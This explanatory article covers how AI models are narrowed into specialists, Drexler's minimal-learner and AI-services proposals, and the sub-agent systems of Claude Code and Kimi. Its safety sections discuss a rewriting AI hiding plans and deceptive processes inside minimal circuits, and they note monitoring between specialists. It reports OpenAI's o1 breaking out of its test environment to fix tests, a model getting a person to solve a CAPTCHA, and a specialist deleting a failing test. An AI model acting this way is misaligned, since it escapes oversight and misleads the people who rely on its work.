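# Specialised copies of AI models: stripping a general model down to one task

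## What it means to make a specialised copy of a model

A general model is a large AI model trained on broad data and usable for many kinds of task. The language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, for example, can each translate a letter, explain a blood test and write a computer program. A specialist is a model, or a running copy of one, narrowed to a single task or subject. Any one task needs only a small part of what a general model has learned, so the model might be able to copy itself, strip each copy down to what one task needs, and assign the tasks to the copies. Eric Drexler proposed a version of this in 2015, in which developers reduce a system to a minimal learner and then train specialists from that learner.

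Some ways of "stripping down" a model change the model itself, and others change only the text it receives or the software it can use.

### Weights, context and running copies

A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple computing units joined by connections of varying strength. The numbers that set those strengths are called weights. Training adjusts the weights over billions or trillions of examples, and they store whatever the model learns. NTIA's *Glossary*, from a US government agency, defines weights as numerical parameters that help determine a model's output, and notes that a fine-tuned model has weights of its own. The weights contain Roman history, for example, only in the sense that a suitable question will get the model to produce it; nobody can open the file and find a page on the subject.

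Context is the text a model can read while it works, such as instructions, documents, the user's question and its own output so far. The weights are roughly like a person's long-term memory, while the context is like the papers on their desk. Many running copies can share one set of weights, each with its own context.

Sub-agents usually work this way. A sub-agent is a running model that does part of a job for another model and returns the result. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, a guide to the company's programming tool, describes one as "an isolated Claude instance with its own context window".

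Some large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which most layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each piece of text. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, which anyone can download, has 2.8 trillion weights, of which 104 billion (under 4%) are active at a time. The word "expert" is a little misleading, because training determines what each one does, and engineers don't assign them subjects such as payroll or cookery. The inactive experts have to stay available because the router may pick them for the next word.

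### Why a copy costs little and a specialist costs work

A model's weights are stored as a file, which is easy to copy. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3 would take up about 2.8 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), but copying it doesn't require repeating that work.

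Each running copy of a model requires computation, memory and energy, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out, so the number of copies is a poor measure of how much work they can do. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes in *What fully automated firms will look like* that once a company has one top-class AI engineer, "the marginal copy costs pennies". That is about right for copying the file but too low for running the engineer all day, and Patel's own essay treats computing power as the limiting factor.

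An exact copy of a model is as general as the original. Making a specialist requires defining the task, collecting examples of it, changing the model and checking the result. For the narrow task of sorting financial headlines into 35 classes, Ghita, Desai and Boier (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation*, generated 500,000 headlines with one model and had a second model, with 32 billion weights, label them. They also advise having experts label a few hundred examples by hand to calibrate the instructions and the labelling model. Some jobs need much less work. Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one.

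Whether specialising a model saves money depends on how often the task comes up. If specialising costs S, and each job costs g on the general model and s on the specialist, the specialist breaks even after S / (g − s) jobs. With invented but plausible figures, a specialist that costs $5,000 to make and cuts the cost of a job from ten cents to two breaks even after 62,500 jobs. Making one to fix a single bug would be a waste of money. Once made, a specialist can be copied as easily as any other model.

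### Narrowing a model for one payroll bug

Suppose a company's payroll program underpays anyone whose night shift runs past midnight on the last day of the month. The company gives a general model the bug report and the code and asks for a fix. For this, the model needs to know the programming language, something about how software handles dates, the company's overtime rules, and enough English to read the bug report.

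A general model knows much that a single task doesn't require. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) observe in *On the creation of narrow AI* that the best coding models also know about Roman history, home cooking and medical diagnostics, none of which is needed to fix a payroll bug. But whoever narrows the model has to guess what the job will require. Danish tax law becomes relevant if the company hires someone in Denmark, and the ability to work out what a long-departed programmer meant by a comment may come from very wide reading.

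The method that changes the model least is to shorten its context. The engineer supplies only the two files that deal with shifts, leaving out the rest of the program and a month of emails about it. The job costs less because the model has less text to process, and there is less irrelevant material to lead it astray. Its weights are unchanged, so it could still answer a question about the emperor Hadrian halfway through the job.

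Another method is to restrict the model's tools, which are software it can operate, such as a file editor, a web browser or a payment system. An engineer might let the model edit the payroll code and run the tests, but block its access to the internet and the bank. This limits the harm a mistake can do, but the model could still use a browser just as well if someone gave it one back. Sub-agents usually combine these two methods. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a sub-agent gets its own context, its own standing instructions and a set of permitted tools, and by default runs on the same model as the conversation that started it. It is assigned a specialised task but keeps all of the general model's knowledge.

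Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, which here might be several thousand old payroll bugs and their fixes. Michaud and colleagues note that most of today's domain-specific models are made this way. The training improves the model's payroll work but is not designed to remove what it knows about Hadrian. Some unrelated knowledge may fade as the weights change, but only haphazardly, as a side effect.

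LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular form of fine-tuning, cannot erase anything from the original weights because it freezes them and trains a small addition instead. Removing the addition restores the full general model. For each grid of weights W that LoRA adapts, the specialist uses W + (α/r)·BA, where α is a scaling factor and B and A are two thin grids learned in training. The rank, r, sets how thin they are. A 4,096 by 4,096 grid W has nearly 17 million entries, while at rank 16, B and A together have about 131,000, less than 1% as many.

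Pruning deletes parts of a trained network. The survey *Software Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as removing redundant neurons or weights. Ghita and colleagues also remove attention heads (the parts that relate words in a text to one another) and entire layers. They measure how much each layer changes its input and remove layers starting with those that barely change it.

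Such measurements need sample text, called a calibration set, which for the payroll specialist would be a collection of payroll code. *UniComp* (2026) explains that calibration data determines which weights survive. If the sample contains no leap years, the parts of the model that deal with 29 February may look expendable. In a mixture-of-experts model, the engineer can also drop the experts that the router seldom picks for payroll code.

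Pruning removes parts of a network, but it is harder to say whether it removes the model's knowledge of Roman history. If history and payroll occupied separate neurons, pruning could remove one without harming the other, but Michaud and colleagues find that skills often have no such separate place in a network. Pruning can therefore damage the payroll skill and still leave much of the history behind. Unlearning instead targets a chosen body of knowledge or skill and changes a trained model so that the model loses it, without necessarily making the model smaller.

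Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. (Drexler's "intelligence distillation" is a different idea.) The student can learn from the teacher's finished answers alone, or also from the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next word, which carry more information. In the payroll case, the general model would repair thousands of bugs and the student would learn to produce the same repairs.

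The student's other knowledge depends on its starting point. A blank network trained only on payroll repairs can learn about Hadrian only if the teacher's outputs mention him. But developers often start from a pruned copy of the teacher, as Ghita and colleagues do, and that student inherits whatever knowledge the pruning left.

The last method is to train a new model without the unneeded data. If the data leaves out Roman history, there is none to remove later, though the model may still infer some of what was omitted. This is the most direct way to keep knowledge out of a model, but it makes no sense for fixing one bug. The first stage of training a general model takes weeks or months, and a narrower model would still need data from which to learn programming. Michaud and colleagues also raise the possibility that some narrow skills may build on simpler ones that only broader data would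 teach.

### Cheaper, less able, better behaved

Arguments for specialised models often treat three claims as one: that the model is cheaper, that it cannot do other things, and that it has no unwanted aims. Each claim needs separate evidence.

Cost is the easiest to check because it appears on the bill. A smaller network does fewer calculations per word, and a shorter context gives it fewer words to process. Fine-tuning alone saves nothing per word, since the network stays the same size; any saving has to come from using a smaller model or needing fewer attempts. Deleting facts may also save less than expected. Patel argues that a plumbing model doesn't need particle physics, but that facts take up so little room that specialists will probably keep most of them and differ mainly in skills and tacit knowledge. Patel compares them to the body's cells, which each carry the full genome but use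 only a fraction of it. This is speculation, and Patel gives the essay as a whole a 25% chance of being roughly right, but it is a fair objection to the assumption that unused knowledge must be expensive.

The claim that a specialist cannot do other things is about capability, meaning what a model is able to do, whether or not it does it. Much of the safety case for specialised models depends on this claim. Michaud and colleagues suggest that narrow systems may have fewer dangerous capabilities, for instance with chemical or biological weapons, and may be easier to understand and verify. A model lacks a dangerous capability only if the knowledge behind it is gone. If a payroll model answers a chemistry question with "I only handle payroll", that is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone, because a differently worded question or a little more training might bring it out.

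Unwanted aims fall under what Bengio and colleagues call misalignment, a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions or values. A specialist that knows only about payroll could still tend to delete a failing test when it cannot repair the code. Hidden motivations, which shape behaviour without showing in ordinary use or testing, are even harder to rule out.

European regulators draw much the same distinction. In July 2025 the European Commission released a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code's safety chapter, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, lists model capabilities, model propensities and "affordances" under separate headings. CSET gives a tendency to hallucinate, or make things up, as an example of a propensity,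 and the degree of human oversight as an example of an affordance. The Code lists the ability to use tools as a capability and access to tools as an affordance, so blocking the payroll model's browser changes its affordances but not its capabilities.

In practice, one of the three claims can be true of a model when another is false. A full-sized model that has unlearned chemistry may be less able but no cheaper to run, and a small fine-tuned model may be very cheap to run but still explain chemistry fairly well.

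### Who makes the specialist

An engineer can use any of these methods, from shortening the context to training a new model, and increasingly a general model can too. Claude Code users can ask Claude to define a new sub-agent, including its instructions and list of tools, and Claude then decides when to give it work. To change weights, a model also needs access to the weight file, chips, and training software. With those, it could in principle run the fine-tuning or pruning itself. Patel imagines a central AI that is constantly "spawning specialized distilled copies" and reabsorbing what they learn.

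Much of the expense of making a specialist is skilled labour, so if a model does that labour, specialists become worth making for much smaller jobs. Specialists are also hard to check. Whoever makes one chooses the training examples, the calibration set and usually the tests, and a blind spot in the maker can pass into all of them. A person can read a sub-agent's instructions in a minute or two and object, but nobody can check several billion altered weights by reading them.

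The EU Code treats "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems" as one way humans could lose control of a model. A specialised payroll model is a very minor instance of this, but the company still has to choose between letting the general model write the tests for its own specialised copy and asking someone in accounts who knows what a correct payslip looks like to write them.

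## Drexler's 2015 proposal: reduce a system to a minimal learner, then teach specialists

In *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), Eric Drexler considered how to make specialists when an AI system that nobody understands or trusts has to do most of the work. This is much harder than making a specialist to fix a company's payroll bug, where an accountant can test the specialist. Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, wrote the report at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024. He proposed having the system rewrite itself as the smallest program that can still learn, then teaching copies of that program one subject each.

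Drexler's proposal is a stopgap for a scenario in which AI systems have become able to improve AI systems, so progress is about to speed up sharply. In this scenario, nobody can tell what is going on inside these systems, but commercial and other pressures mean that people will use them anyway. Nobody has a full solution to the dangers of a superintelligent agent, a system far more capable than people that pursues its own goals in the world. The proposal might allow more time for research, and safe specialists might help with it.

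The scheme depends on separating the ability to learn from the knowledge it produces. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has since wished for the same separation. An infant knows no Portuguese but can learn it, and may grow up to be a professor. Drexler therefore counts a system as superintelligent if it learns far better than people do, even if it knows almost nothing yet.

### Asking the system for a smaller version of itself

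Drexler writes AI improvement as an operation with three inputs:

Improve(base-AI, object-AI, metric(tasks, smarter)) → smarter-AI

The base-AI does the rewriting, the object-AI is the system it rewrites, and the metric is the yardstick for the result. Nothing requires the yardstick to be intelligence. Developers could ask for the smallest system that still passes the tests, and could put the same system in both places:

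Improve(initial-AI, initial-AI, metric(tasks, min-MDL)) → MDL-distilled-AI

Drexler's tests come after a period of teaching, so a candidate passes by learning well and needn't know the material beforehand. If the tests required prior knowledge of facts, even the smallest passing system would have to contain those facts. Choosing the smallest system that passes Drexler's tests gives the most compact general learner that the initial AI can build with its resources, which may not be the smallest possible.

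MDL stands for minimum description length, a statistical principle for choosing among rival models of some data. The best model is the one that minimises L(model) + L(data | model), where L is a length in bits. The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and the second is the number needed to describe whatever the model leaves unexplained. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a very short description, because a one-line program can print them, whereas a million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list of results.

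In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) gives a working definition of a learner's description length, L, as the size in bits of the compressed code from which a computer can unpack and construct the learner. The score to minimise is roughly L + λR, where R is the resources the learner uses in developing into working systems, and λ is a small weight that serves only to rule out learners that need excessive computation.

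If an English dictionary takes up five million bits, a learner that includes one scores five million bits worse for size and gains little in the tests, because the teaching material supplies the vocabulary. The search for the smallest learner therefore drops the dictionary. The learner couldn't reconstruct it by reasoning alone. Drexler asks whether its guesses would produce Chinese, English, Klingon or Chicomuceltec, an extinct Mayan language. The same is largely true of history, most of biology, and any chemistry that depends on physical constants such as the mass of the electron. Any knowledge the learner has to keep is probably in mathematics, logic, computer science and similar formal subjects.

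Drexler's method is nearly the reverse of ordinary distillation, which passes a teacher model's knowledge on to a student. Its closest equivalent in use today is the program that builds and trains a blank neural network, which can fit in a few thousand lines, while the weights it produces may fill terabytes. The method also avoids a problem with pruning, which has trouble with skills that have no separate place in a network. Because the method produces a new system, there is no need to find where the old one stored its knowledge of, for example, Roman history.

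The measured size of a learner depends heavily on the language used to describe it. Drexler suggests a high-level language with a library of ready-made algorithms, so that a complicated algorithm adds only the few bits of its index number to the description. He lists the choice of metric among his open questions. This choice matters because a single line could load a trained language model if the library contained one, and the "minimal" learner would then already know a great deal about the world. To prevent this, the metric would have to count the library's contents, or the developers would have to exclude anything trained on data about the world.

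### Teaching the copies

Developers next teach the bare learner general material that helps it learn how to learn, then make many copies and teach each one a single subject. Drexler's examples include a theorem prover, a computer architect and a designer of hypersonic aircraft. He calls controlling what the systems are taught "knowledge metering". Because each copy starts nearly empty, people can use an audited record of its teaching material to infer the limits of what it can know, even if nobody can read its internal workings.

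The limit on a specialist's knowledge has to cover what it could infer as well as what it has read. A system that has seen only mathematics cannot infer who governs Norway, but one that has learned from an airline's maintenance records might infer where the aircraft fly and how heavily the airline uses them. Drexler admits that for informal knowledge of the world, the extent of such inference "may be extraordinarily hard to judge". Auditing is also harder if another AI model wrote the teaching material, since models can pass on traits through text that shows no sign of them.

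After the teaching, developers can repeat the size reduction, using tests from the specialist's subject. This removes whatever the subject doesn't need and can also remove the ability to learn, leaving a fixed system that does one job. Developers can also restrict the system's inputs and outputs. A theorem prover, for example, might accept and return only mathematical expressions.

A specialist can learn from the jobs it does. One that worked on payroll for a year would see names, salaries and shift patterns, and could infer a good deal about the company from its code. Checkpoint and restart prevents this information from accumulating across jobs. Developers save the specialist's state once and begin every job from that copy, which also makes faults easier to reproduce. A single long job could still reveal a lot. Drexler also describes a looser policy, under which specialists keep certain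 results, such as theorems or circuit designs, in a standard compact form.

### An engineering office made of specialists

In an appendix, Drexler describes how specialists might design things together. Suppose an engineer wants a lighter bracket for an aircraft seat. They talk to a "chat-and-sketch-bot", which can interpret the user's language and the field's vocabulary and drawings. The bot produces annotated diagrams and a table of performance criteria. A specification generator turns these into a formal description of the forces the part must bear, the space it may fill, and the most it may weigh.

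The specialists that do the engineering receive only that description. Design generators propose shapes and evaluators score them using a simulation service, repeating the cycle until a design meets the criteria. An explanation generator turns physical descriptions back into something the bot can show the engineer. It also lets the bot report conflicting requirements, such as when no permitted material is both light and strong enough.

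A curator stores designs that are both new and good in a catalogue that the generators can use in later jobs. The system therefore improves with experience even if every specialist starts each job afresh. It accumulates designs for brackets and hinges, and need not keep anything about the people who asked for them.

This arrangement puts knowledge of people in the bot, which plays no part in the design work, and engineering skill in components that may have learned nothing about people. The drawback is that the specification has to include details an experienced engineer would allow for without being asked, such as the fact that passengers kick seats.

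### Plans as surplus information

Drexler extends the argument from facts to plans. A system with a plan to copy itself on to outside computers would have to store some information about which computers to use and how to reach them. Such details are as arbitrary as vocabulary and don't help a learner pass tests of learning. If deleting a k-bit plan leaves the test results unchanged, the version without the plan is selected because it is k bits shorter.

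Drexler also considers the objection that a system might deliberately build its plans into structures that the tasks need, so that nobody could find the plans or remove them safely. He replies that nobody has to find them, because the rewriting process can replace the whole structure with a new, compact one that does the same job. As he puts it, "Needlessly complex structures need not be understood to be discarded." Programmers do something similar when they replace a tangled program with a new one that passes the same tests.

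The reply deals well with a plan hidden in the old system but less well with a dishonest rewriter. In the formula, the initial AI is both the old system and the rewriter, so the system that may be hiding a plan also writes its own replacement. Drexler's 2019 version adds competition between several different systems, each trying to produce the smallest learner. A hidden plan makes a learner larger, so a system that includes one should lose to a system that doesn't. This works if the rivals are about equally good and don't collude. If the untrustworthy system is much better than its rivals, it can include a hidden plan and still produce the smallest learner.

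The argument also applies better to specific plans than to general tendencies. Details about particular computers take up space, but a tendency to gather resources whenever they might be useful could have a very short description, and might even help on a broad set of tests. Drexler's suggested test areas in 2019 include strategic planning, so a learner that passed could make new plans as soon as somebody taught it about the world.

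Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raised a closely related problem in *Open question*. Someone who searches for an algorithm that has predicted well may find what Christiano calls a "daemon", a goal-seeking process that predicts well because only good predictors survive. If conditions change, it may start giving answers that serve its own goals. Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that does a job could contain a daemon. Evan Hubinger argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* that it could, because the smallest circuit may itself do some learning and produce a deceptive process inside it. Both wrote about circuit size, not description length. A few lines of code can run a search through billions of possibilities, so choosing the shortest description probably gives even less protection than choosing the smallest circuit.

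### Stripping before the system has reason to resist

Drexler assumes that AI systems become able to improve AI systems before they become dangerous agents. Developers can then strip the system down while it has no goals that would lead it to interfere. If the dangerous agents come first, he assumes developers can return to an early, harmless checkpoint and redevelop the ability by a different path. Both versions require good records and backups, which he points out are normal research practice.

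There is already some evidence against the optimistic version of this assumption, in which AI models show no unwanted initiative until they have the ability Drexler needs. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares recall that OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. Another OpenAI model came up with a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. Neither model was a dangerous superintelligence, but both showed some unwanted initiative while far from being able to rewrite themselves as minimal superintelligent learners.

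Language models pick up broad knowledge of the world in the first stage of training, and a checkpoint from before that stage can't do anything useful. Drexler argued in 2019 that developers could redevelop the ability to design learning systems on fairly abstract problems, because designing a system that learns a task doesn't require detailed facts about the task. This may be right, but the language models that now write AI research code learned to do so from enormous amounts of human text, and a system that learned the same skill from abstract problems alone would be very different from them.

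### Safe parts and a risky whole

Narrow specialists are of limited use alone, so people will combine them, and Drexler concedes that a combination can be unsafe even when each specialist is safe. His examples of successful combinations include engineering teams, market economies and the regions of the brain that handle sight, hearing and movement. Each combination can do things that none of its parts can. Combined specialists could likewise have "emergent and effectively unconstrained superintelligent capabilities", so he says his techniques cannot ensure safety by themselves.

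Suppose one specialist knows chemistry and nothing about people, another writes persuasive letters, and another plans deliveries. None of them could organise a poisoning alone, but the group perhaps could if it gained a fourth specialist that breaks jobs into pieces and passes the results along. Breaking up tasks is itself a specialty in Drexler's scheme, and it is hard to keep narrow because a specialist that divides work has to understand roughly what all the others can do.

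Testing each specialist separately is not enough. Twenty specialists need twenty sets of individual tests, but they form 190 pairs and more than a million possible groups. Drexler suggests filtering what passes between people and the system and monitoring what passes between specialists. Monitoring should be easier when the messages contain only forces and dimensions than when they are ordinary prose. He grants that a system built to his engineering template could still carry unacceptable risks. Circuit design and strategic planning both involve working out the steps towards a goal, and there is no sharp boundary between them.

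### From minimal learners to AI services

By 2019 Drexler had centred his theory on combining specialised systems. He argued that general intelligence could take the form of "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform bounded tasks. When a new task comes up, services that specialise in AI development build a new service for it. Together the services could eventually do anything, including further AI research, without a single self-improving agent in charge. Drexler was arguing against the common picture of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as such an agent. Developers can test separate services one by one, compare rival versions and use some services to look for faults in others.

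The minimal learner reappears in Drexler's 2019 report as a "learning kernel", one possible safer option for developers who have already come close to building a dangerous agent. His main model of a safe service is now a translation system that might have a superhuman knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering. He considers it safe because its job is limited to translating the text it is given, and optimising it for quality and efficiency should direct all its computation to that job. The 2015 specialist was supposed to be safe largely because of what it didn't know, whereas the translator's safety depends on what it is disposed to do with its knowledge, which is much harder to check by auditing the teaching material.

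Drexler warns that AI services could help people build the agents he hopes to make unnecessary, and could serve malicious users just as well as others. He sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and calls for more research on how agent-like behaviour might emerge from interacting services.

In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023), Matthew Barnett still agreed with much of Drexler's 2019 report but found that it had neglected foundation models, which are general models that developers adapt to many uses. Barnett had understood the report to mean that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy, though he allowed that Drexler may not have meant this. In practice, most developers make specialists by fine-tuning a general model. This saves them from teaching English to an empty learner every time, but it leaves most of the model's other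 knowledge in place.

In *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), Drexler writes that he had "no idea" how strong and general language models would become, but maintains that specialists will win on economic grounds. Training a model takes computation roughly proportional to its number of weights, N, times the amount of training text. The best amount of text is proportional to N, so the computation grows as N². The computation needed to train one model with 500 billion weights could therefore train 100 models with 50 billion each, or 10,000 with 5 billion. Together, the smaller models would have 10 to 100 times as many weights as the large one, and they would process 10 to 100 times as much text per dollar.

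The arithmetic is right but overstates the advantage of specialists. Each of the 10,000 models would need its own copy of English and common sense, so their combined knowledge would grow by much less than their combined size. Drexler notes that specialists also require expert-made training data and someone to coordinate them, and expects AI assistance to reduce the work involved in both. His evidence that industry has already moved in this direction is weak, coming mostly from a footnote that Anthropic's Claude wrote from another AI system's research and that carries a warning not to cite its claims as facts. A better example is Biomni, a Stanford system in which a language model directs 150 specialised biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases.

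In this version, generality is itself a specialty, handled by a large model that interprets requests and chooses which specialists to call. Drexler suggests that developers could still limit what this orchestrator knows by filtering and rewriting its training data, and give it access to outside sources only as needed. This extends knowledge metering to the component that most needs breadth. He also recognises that the earlier problem with combinations takes a new form here, since an orchestrator with very modest abilities of its own could direct enormous AI resources.

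### Whether narrow systems can compete

Another criticism is that people probably wouldn't choose bounded specialists, even if they were safe. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* compares AI systems that only give information with systems that act. The essay isn't specifically about Drexler's specialists, some of which may be agents with bounded jobs, but it is relevant to any scheme that keeps people or restrictions between an AI system and its results.

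Part of Branwen's case is about speed. If people account for a fraction h of the time a process takes, speeding up the rest can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. A trading program that spends half its time waiting for human approval can at best double its speed. Branwen also describes "advanced chess", in which people and chess programs play as teams. At first grandmasters chose most moves, but by about 2007 human mistakes decided many games, including clicks on the wrong square.

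Branwen's other argument is a more direct problem for knowledge metering. He argues that a system learns better if it can choose which examples to study, how long to think about each and what new data to collect. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo reached professional level by learning to predict the moves in human games. It became superhuman by playing against itself and reaching positions that the human games didn't contain. A specialist that studies only a fixed, audited syllabus gives up some of that advantage, and how much depends on the subject. A theorem prover can generate its own practice problems without learning anything about the outside world, but a business adviser can't.

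Drexler answers some of these objections. He accepts reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, as a way of making services, but argues that success in training needn't give the finished system open-ended goals. He also thinks that people can supervise basic AI research from outside the fast loop in which AI systems do the work. Machines may have to make split-second tactical decisions, but in strategy quality matters more than speed, and a leader in a hurry could pick from a short list of excellent options. Events so far support Branwen's view that people want agents. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that AI companies are trying to build them because it makes business sense and users ask for them. Drexler's case is stronger on whether those agents also need to be unified and open-ended.

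In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks that services will probably replace people in most difficult mental work before anyone builds a single superhuman AGI. His main objection is that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent.

Ngo doesn't see how separate services for understanding, writing and AI safety could have shared the work on his own essay. To write it, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which came from conversations and wide reading and changed as he wrote. Tasks also draw on many of the same mental abilities, so it may be more efficient to put those abilities in one system that picks up new tasks quickly. The success of foundation models is good evidence for this. Drexler replies that large organisations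 already achieve superhuman results by dividing knowledge and labour, and that broad abilities work best as combinations of focused ones. Both can be right about different parts of a system, since developers may use one general model for many jobs and still run it as separate agents with separate duties.

Ngo is most worried about the service that would combine the others by assigning them work. It would need a broad understanding of the world and would have to follow complex plans over long periods, which makes it hard to keep bounded. If it had goals of its own, it could use the other services to pursue them. Ngo guesses that Drexler would build this overseer from bounded services too, in which case their disagreement is about how well it would perform.

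Competition could also push people out of decision-making. Ngo sees no reason for a company to keep a chief executive who can't improve on one AI system's advice or on the way another carries it out. The combined system might then receive an open-ended goal, such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats. Drexler expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority unless somebody forces them out. That is plausible for a head of government, but shareholders can dismiss a chief executive.

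Ngo expects unified agents to overtake collections of services eventually, and doubts that countries could agree to stop everyone from building them. Drexler answers that a world with superintelligent services could prepare its defences before such agents appear. Preparing would take time, and he concedes that the same services would make the agents easier to build.

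## Sub-agents in current products: a narrower context, the same knowledge

AI products already divide jobs among models, somewhat as Drexler's services would. They mostly use sub-agents that run on the same general model and keep all its knowledge, but some newer systems pass routine work to a much smaller model, which can save a lot of money.

### How a lead model hands over work

Suppose an engineer asks Claude Code to fix the payroll bug. Claude could read every file that mentions shifts, but all that text would stay in its context for the rest of the job. It can instead give the search to a sub-agent. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes the procedure.

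Claude chooses a type of sub-agent from short descriptions of the available ones. It then writes a brief, such as "find the code that splits a shift between two dates, and report file names and line numbers". Claude Code starts a new instance and gives it the brief, the standing instructions for its type and a limited set of tools. The built-in type for searching code, for example, can read files but not change them. Most types also receive the project's general notes and a summary of recent changes to the code. The new instance doesn't see the engineer's conversation with Claude or the files Claude has already read. When it has an answer, it writes a report, and only the report goes back to Claude.

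The quality of the brief matters because the sub-agent receives little other information about the job. If the brief omits that the engineer has ruled out changing the database, the sub-agent may propose changing it. Claude Code also offers a "fork", a sub-agent that inherits the whole conversation. This avoids the problem, but the fork's context has to include all the earlier text that an ordinary sub-agent starts without. Sub-agents can start sub-agents of their own, by default up to three layers below the main conversation.

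The empty start resembles checkpoint and restart in Drexler's scheme. A sub-agent's findings from one job don't carry over to the next unless Claude resumes the same sub-agent or the user gives it a folder for notes. But Drexler's specialist would restart with knowledge of one subject, whereas a new Claude instance starts with everything Claude learned in training.

Instructions that describe a sub-agent as a payroll specialist affect how it uses its knowledge, not how much it has. Users can run the sub-agent on a cheaper model, such as Claude Haiku, but Haiku is also a general model.

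### Training a model to run a swarm

Claude Code users can write instructions that shape how it delegates. Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K2.5 model to delegate. The launch announcement, *Kimi K2.5*, describes an "agent swarm" of up to 100 sub-agents that take up to 1,500 steps between them, with no roles fixed in advance. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* gives limits of 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps for the later K2.6.

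The technical report by the company's Kimi Team, also titled *Kimi K2.5* (2026), explains the training. The lead model learns by reinforcement learning, while the sub-agents run on fixed copies saved earlier in training and learn nothing. The team froze them because it is hard to assign credit or blame within a group. A correct final answer may hide a sub-agent's mistake, and a wrong one may come from a single bad report. The lead model's reward is

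r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

where r_perf measures the quality of the final result. The term r_parallel rewards the lead model for starting sub-agents, because otherwise it tends to settle into doing everything itself. That reward alone would encourage it to start pointless ones, so r_finish rewards subtasks that sub-agents complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, which leaves only the result to count.

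The team also limits how long a job may take, measured in "critical steps". Each stage counts as the lead model's own steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent. If three sub-agents take 10, 12 and 40 steps and the lead model takes one, the stage counts as 41 steps, although the total is 63. Splitting the 40-step task in two would shorten the stage, but reducing the other two sub-agents' work would not.

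On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the swarm raised K2.5's score from 60.6% to 78.4%. On WideSearch, which involves collecting many items, the score rose from 72.7% to 79.0%, and the swarm reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. But a single K2.5 agent achieved most of the BrowseComp gain, scoring 74.9%, by discarding its accumulated context when it grew too long, so the swarm's main advantage over that agent may be speed.

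The lead model makes one sub-agent a fact-checker and another a biologist through the briefs it writes for them. The Kimi Team calls these sub-agents "domain-specialized", although nobody trained them in separate domains.

### Quality, tokens and the organisation chart

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, reports that a team of agents outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test. In the team, Opus 4 planned the research and several instances of the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 searched in parallel. One task was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided up the list and succeeded, while the single agent searched slowly, one query at a time, and failed.

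The team also used far more tokens, the word fragments that models process and companies charge for. Anthropic found that a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so the team costs nearly four times as much as the single agent if the price per token is the same. In a separate analysis of BrowseComp, the number of tokens explained 80% of the variation in scores. Much of the 90% gain may therefore come from doing more work rather than from how the work was divided. Separate contexts still help, because all that text would not fit in a single agent's context.

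Early versions delegated badly, and some started 50 sub-agents for a simple question. When the lead model told its sub-agents only to research the semiconductor shortage, one looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Anthropic then taught the lead model to give each sub-agent an objective, a format for its answer, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. It also suggested using one agent for a simple fact, two to four for a comparison, and more than ten only for complex research. Anthropic considered most programming a poor fit for sub-agents at the time, because fewer parts of it can run in parallel and models weren't yet good at coordinating.

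By October 2026 Anthropic was advising many business customers to use fewer sub-agents. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) draws on comparisons across several companies' systems, in which a single agent with "skills" (sets of instructions it loads only when a task needs them) frequently produced better work than a group of sub-agents, often at lower cost and with less delay. One company had put a dozen specialist sub-agents behind the agent its customers talked to. It struggled to keep the experience consistent, and the extra delay annoyed people.

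Anthropic blames two habits. Designers add components that sort requests, plan the work and pass it to the right specialist, although newer models can do all this unaided. Companies also tend to give each department its own sub-agent, so the system copies the organisation chart. A customer who wants to return a jacket and put the refund towards a larger one then has to deal with two sub-agents, only because the company splits the work between two departments. In many of these cases, Anthropic thinks one clear set of instructions, four or five simple data tools and firm checks on the output would do most of what the sub-agents do.

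Anthropic still recommends sub-agents when a crowded context measurably harms a single agent's work, or when tasks can run in parallel and nobody needs their contexts afterwards. Sub-agents can also help an agent that has conflicting instructions or trouble choosing among its tools.

The 2026 advice is compatible with the 2025 results because looking up hundreds of board members can be split into independent searches, unlike a conversation with a customer. When every sub-agent has the same weights, dividing work by subject adds handovers, where information can be lost, without adding expertise.

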